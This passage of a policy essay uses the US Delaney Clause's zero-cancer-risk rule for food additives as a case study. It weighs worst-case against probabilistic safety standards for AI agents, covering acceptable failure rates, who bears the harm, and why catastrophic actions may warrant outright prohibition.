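The United States tried the stricter approach in food law. The Delaney Clause of 1958 prohibits any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

The clause became less practical as laboratories learned to detect ever smaller traces and tested more substances on animals. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to make an exception for negligible risks. It approved two dyes after estimating a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in 9 million for one and one in 19 billion for the other. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the law allowed no such exception. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another court reached the same conclusion about pesticide residues in processed food.

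By then the National Research Council had described what it called the Delaney paradox. The clause could keep out a new pesticide with a slight cancer risk while an older and more dangerous one stayed in use.

Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney clause in 1996. The new standard for residues is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", which in practice allows a lifetime cancer risk of around one in a million. The clause still applies to additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA relied on it to withdraw approval for the dye Red No. 3, which had caused tumours in male rats, even though the agency said the mechanism doesn't occur in humans.

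This history partly supports the competition argument. The zero-risk rule blocked useful products, and Congress narrowed it where the loss was large. But that change took 38 years, and most of the rule survived. Food companies couldn't gain customers by accepting a slight cancer risk, because the clause applied to their rivals too. A worst-case standard can evidently last a long time in a competitive industry if a law imposes it on everyone and substitutes are available. It helped that an inspector can check whether a food contains a banned dye, which is much easier than checking whether an agent is safe in every case.

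### What will happen and what should happen

Probabilistic standards will probably govern most of what agents do, and to a large extent they already do. Regulators accepted ACAS X partly on simulated collision rates, AI companies argue that their models are safe enough, and the EU AI Act refers to acceptable risk. Worst-case guarantees are more likely to last for narrow properties, such as which tools an untrusted email can trigger or how far a car must stay behind another. They reduce performance less in these cases, and engineers can state exactly what they guarantee. This forecast could turn out wrong if researchers find worst-case guarantees that block very little useful work, or if a serious accident leads legislators to demand them.

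Competition can make a probabilistic standard common without making it right, so whether agents *should* meet only such a standard is a separate question. At one failure in 10,000 tasks, each extra dollar of work comes with $5 of harm, but a developer that pays for only a tenth of the harm still earns a profit. Even if every developer accepted that failure rate, the extra work would cause more harm than it is worth.

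The threshold of one in 50,000 isn't necessarily fair either, because it is based on total gains and losses, regardless of who gets them. At 100 million tasks a day, it allows 2,000 people to lose $10,000 each so that other people can have 20 million more tasks done. The people who lose money may never have used the agent. Someone who thinks nobody should impose such a loss on a stranger could reasonably demand a lower rate or full compensation. Refusals can also harm people, such as patients whose prescriptions contain errors the agent would have caught.

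A probabilistic standard is easiest to defend when failures are small, independent and reversible, and when somebody can measure how often they happen. For the worst harms, that measurement is impossible. If a single failure could cost $1 trillion, gaining 20 cents' worth of extra work per task would justify the risk only if the failure rate were below one in 5 trillion tasks. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 15 trillion tasks without a failure, or 411 years at 100 million tasks a day. No test record could justify letting an agent take an action that might cause such a failure, so even someone who accepts failure rates elsewhere has good reason to prohibit it. The prohibition could also fail if the model of the world behind it were wrong, but engineers can examine that model before anyone has to rely on it.
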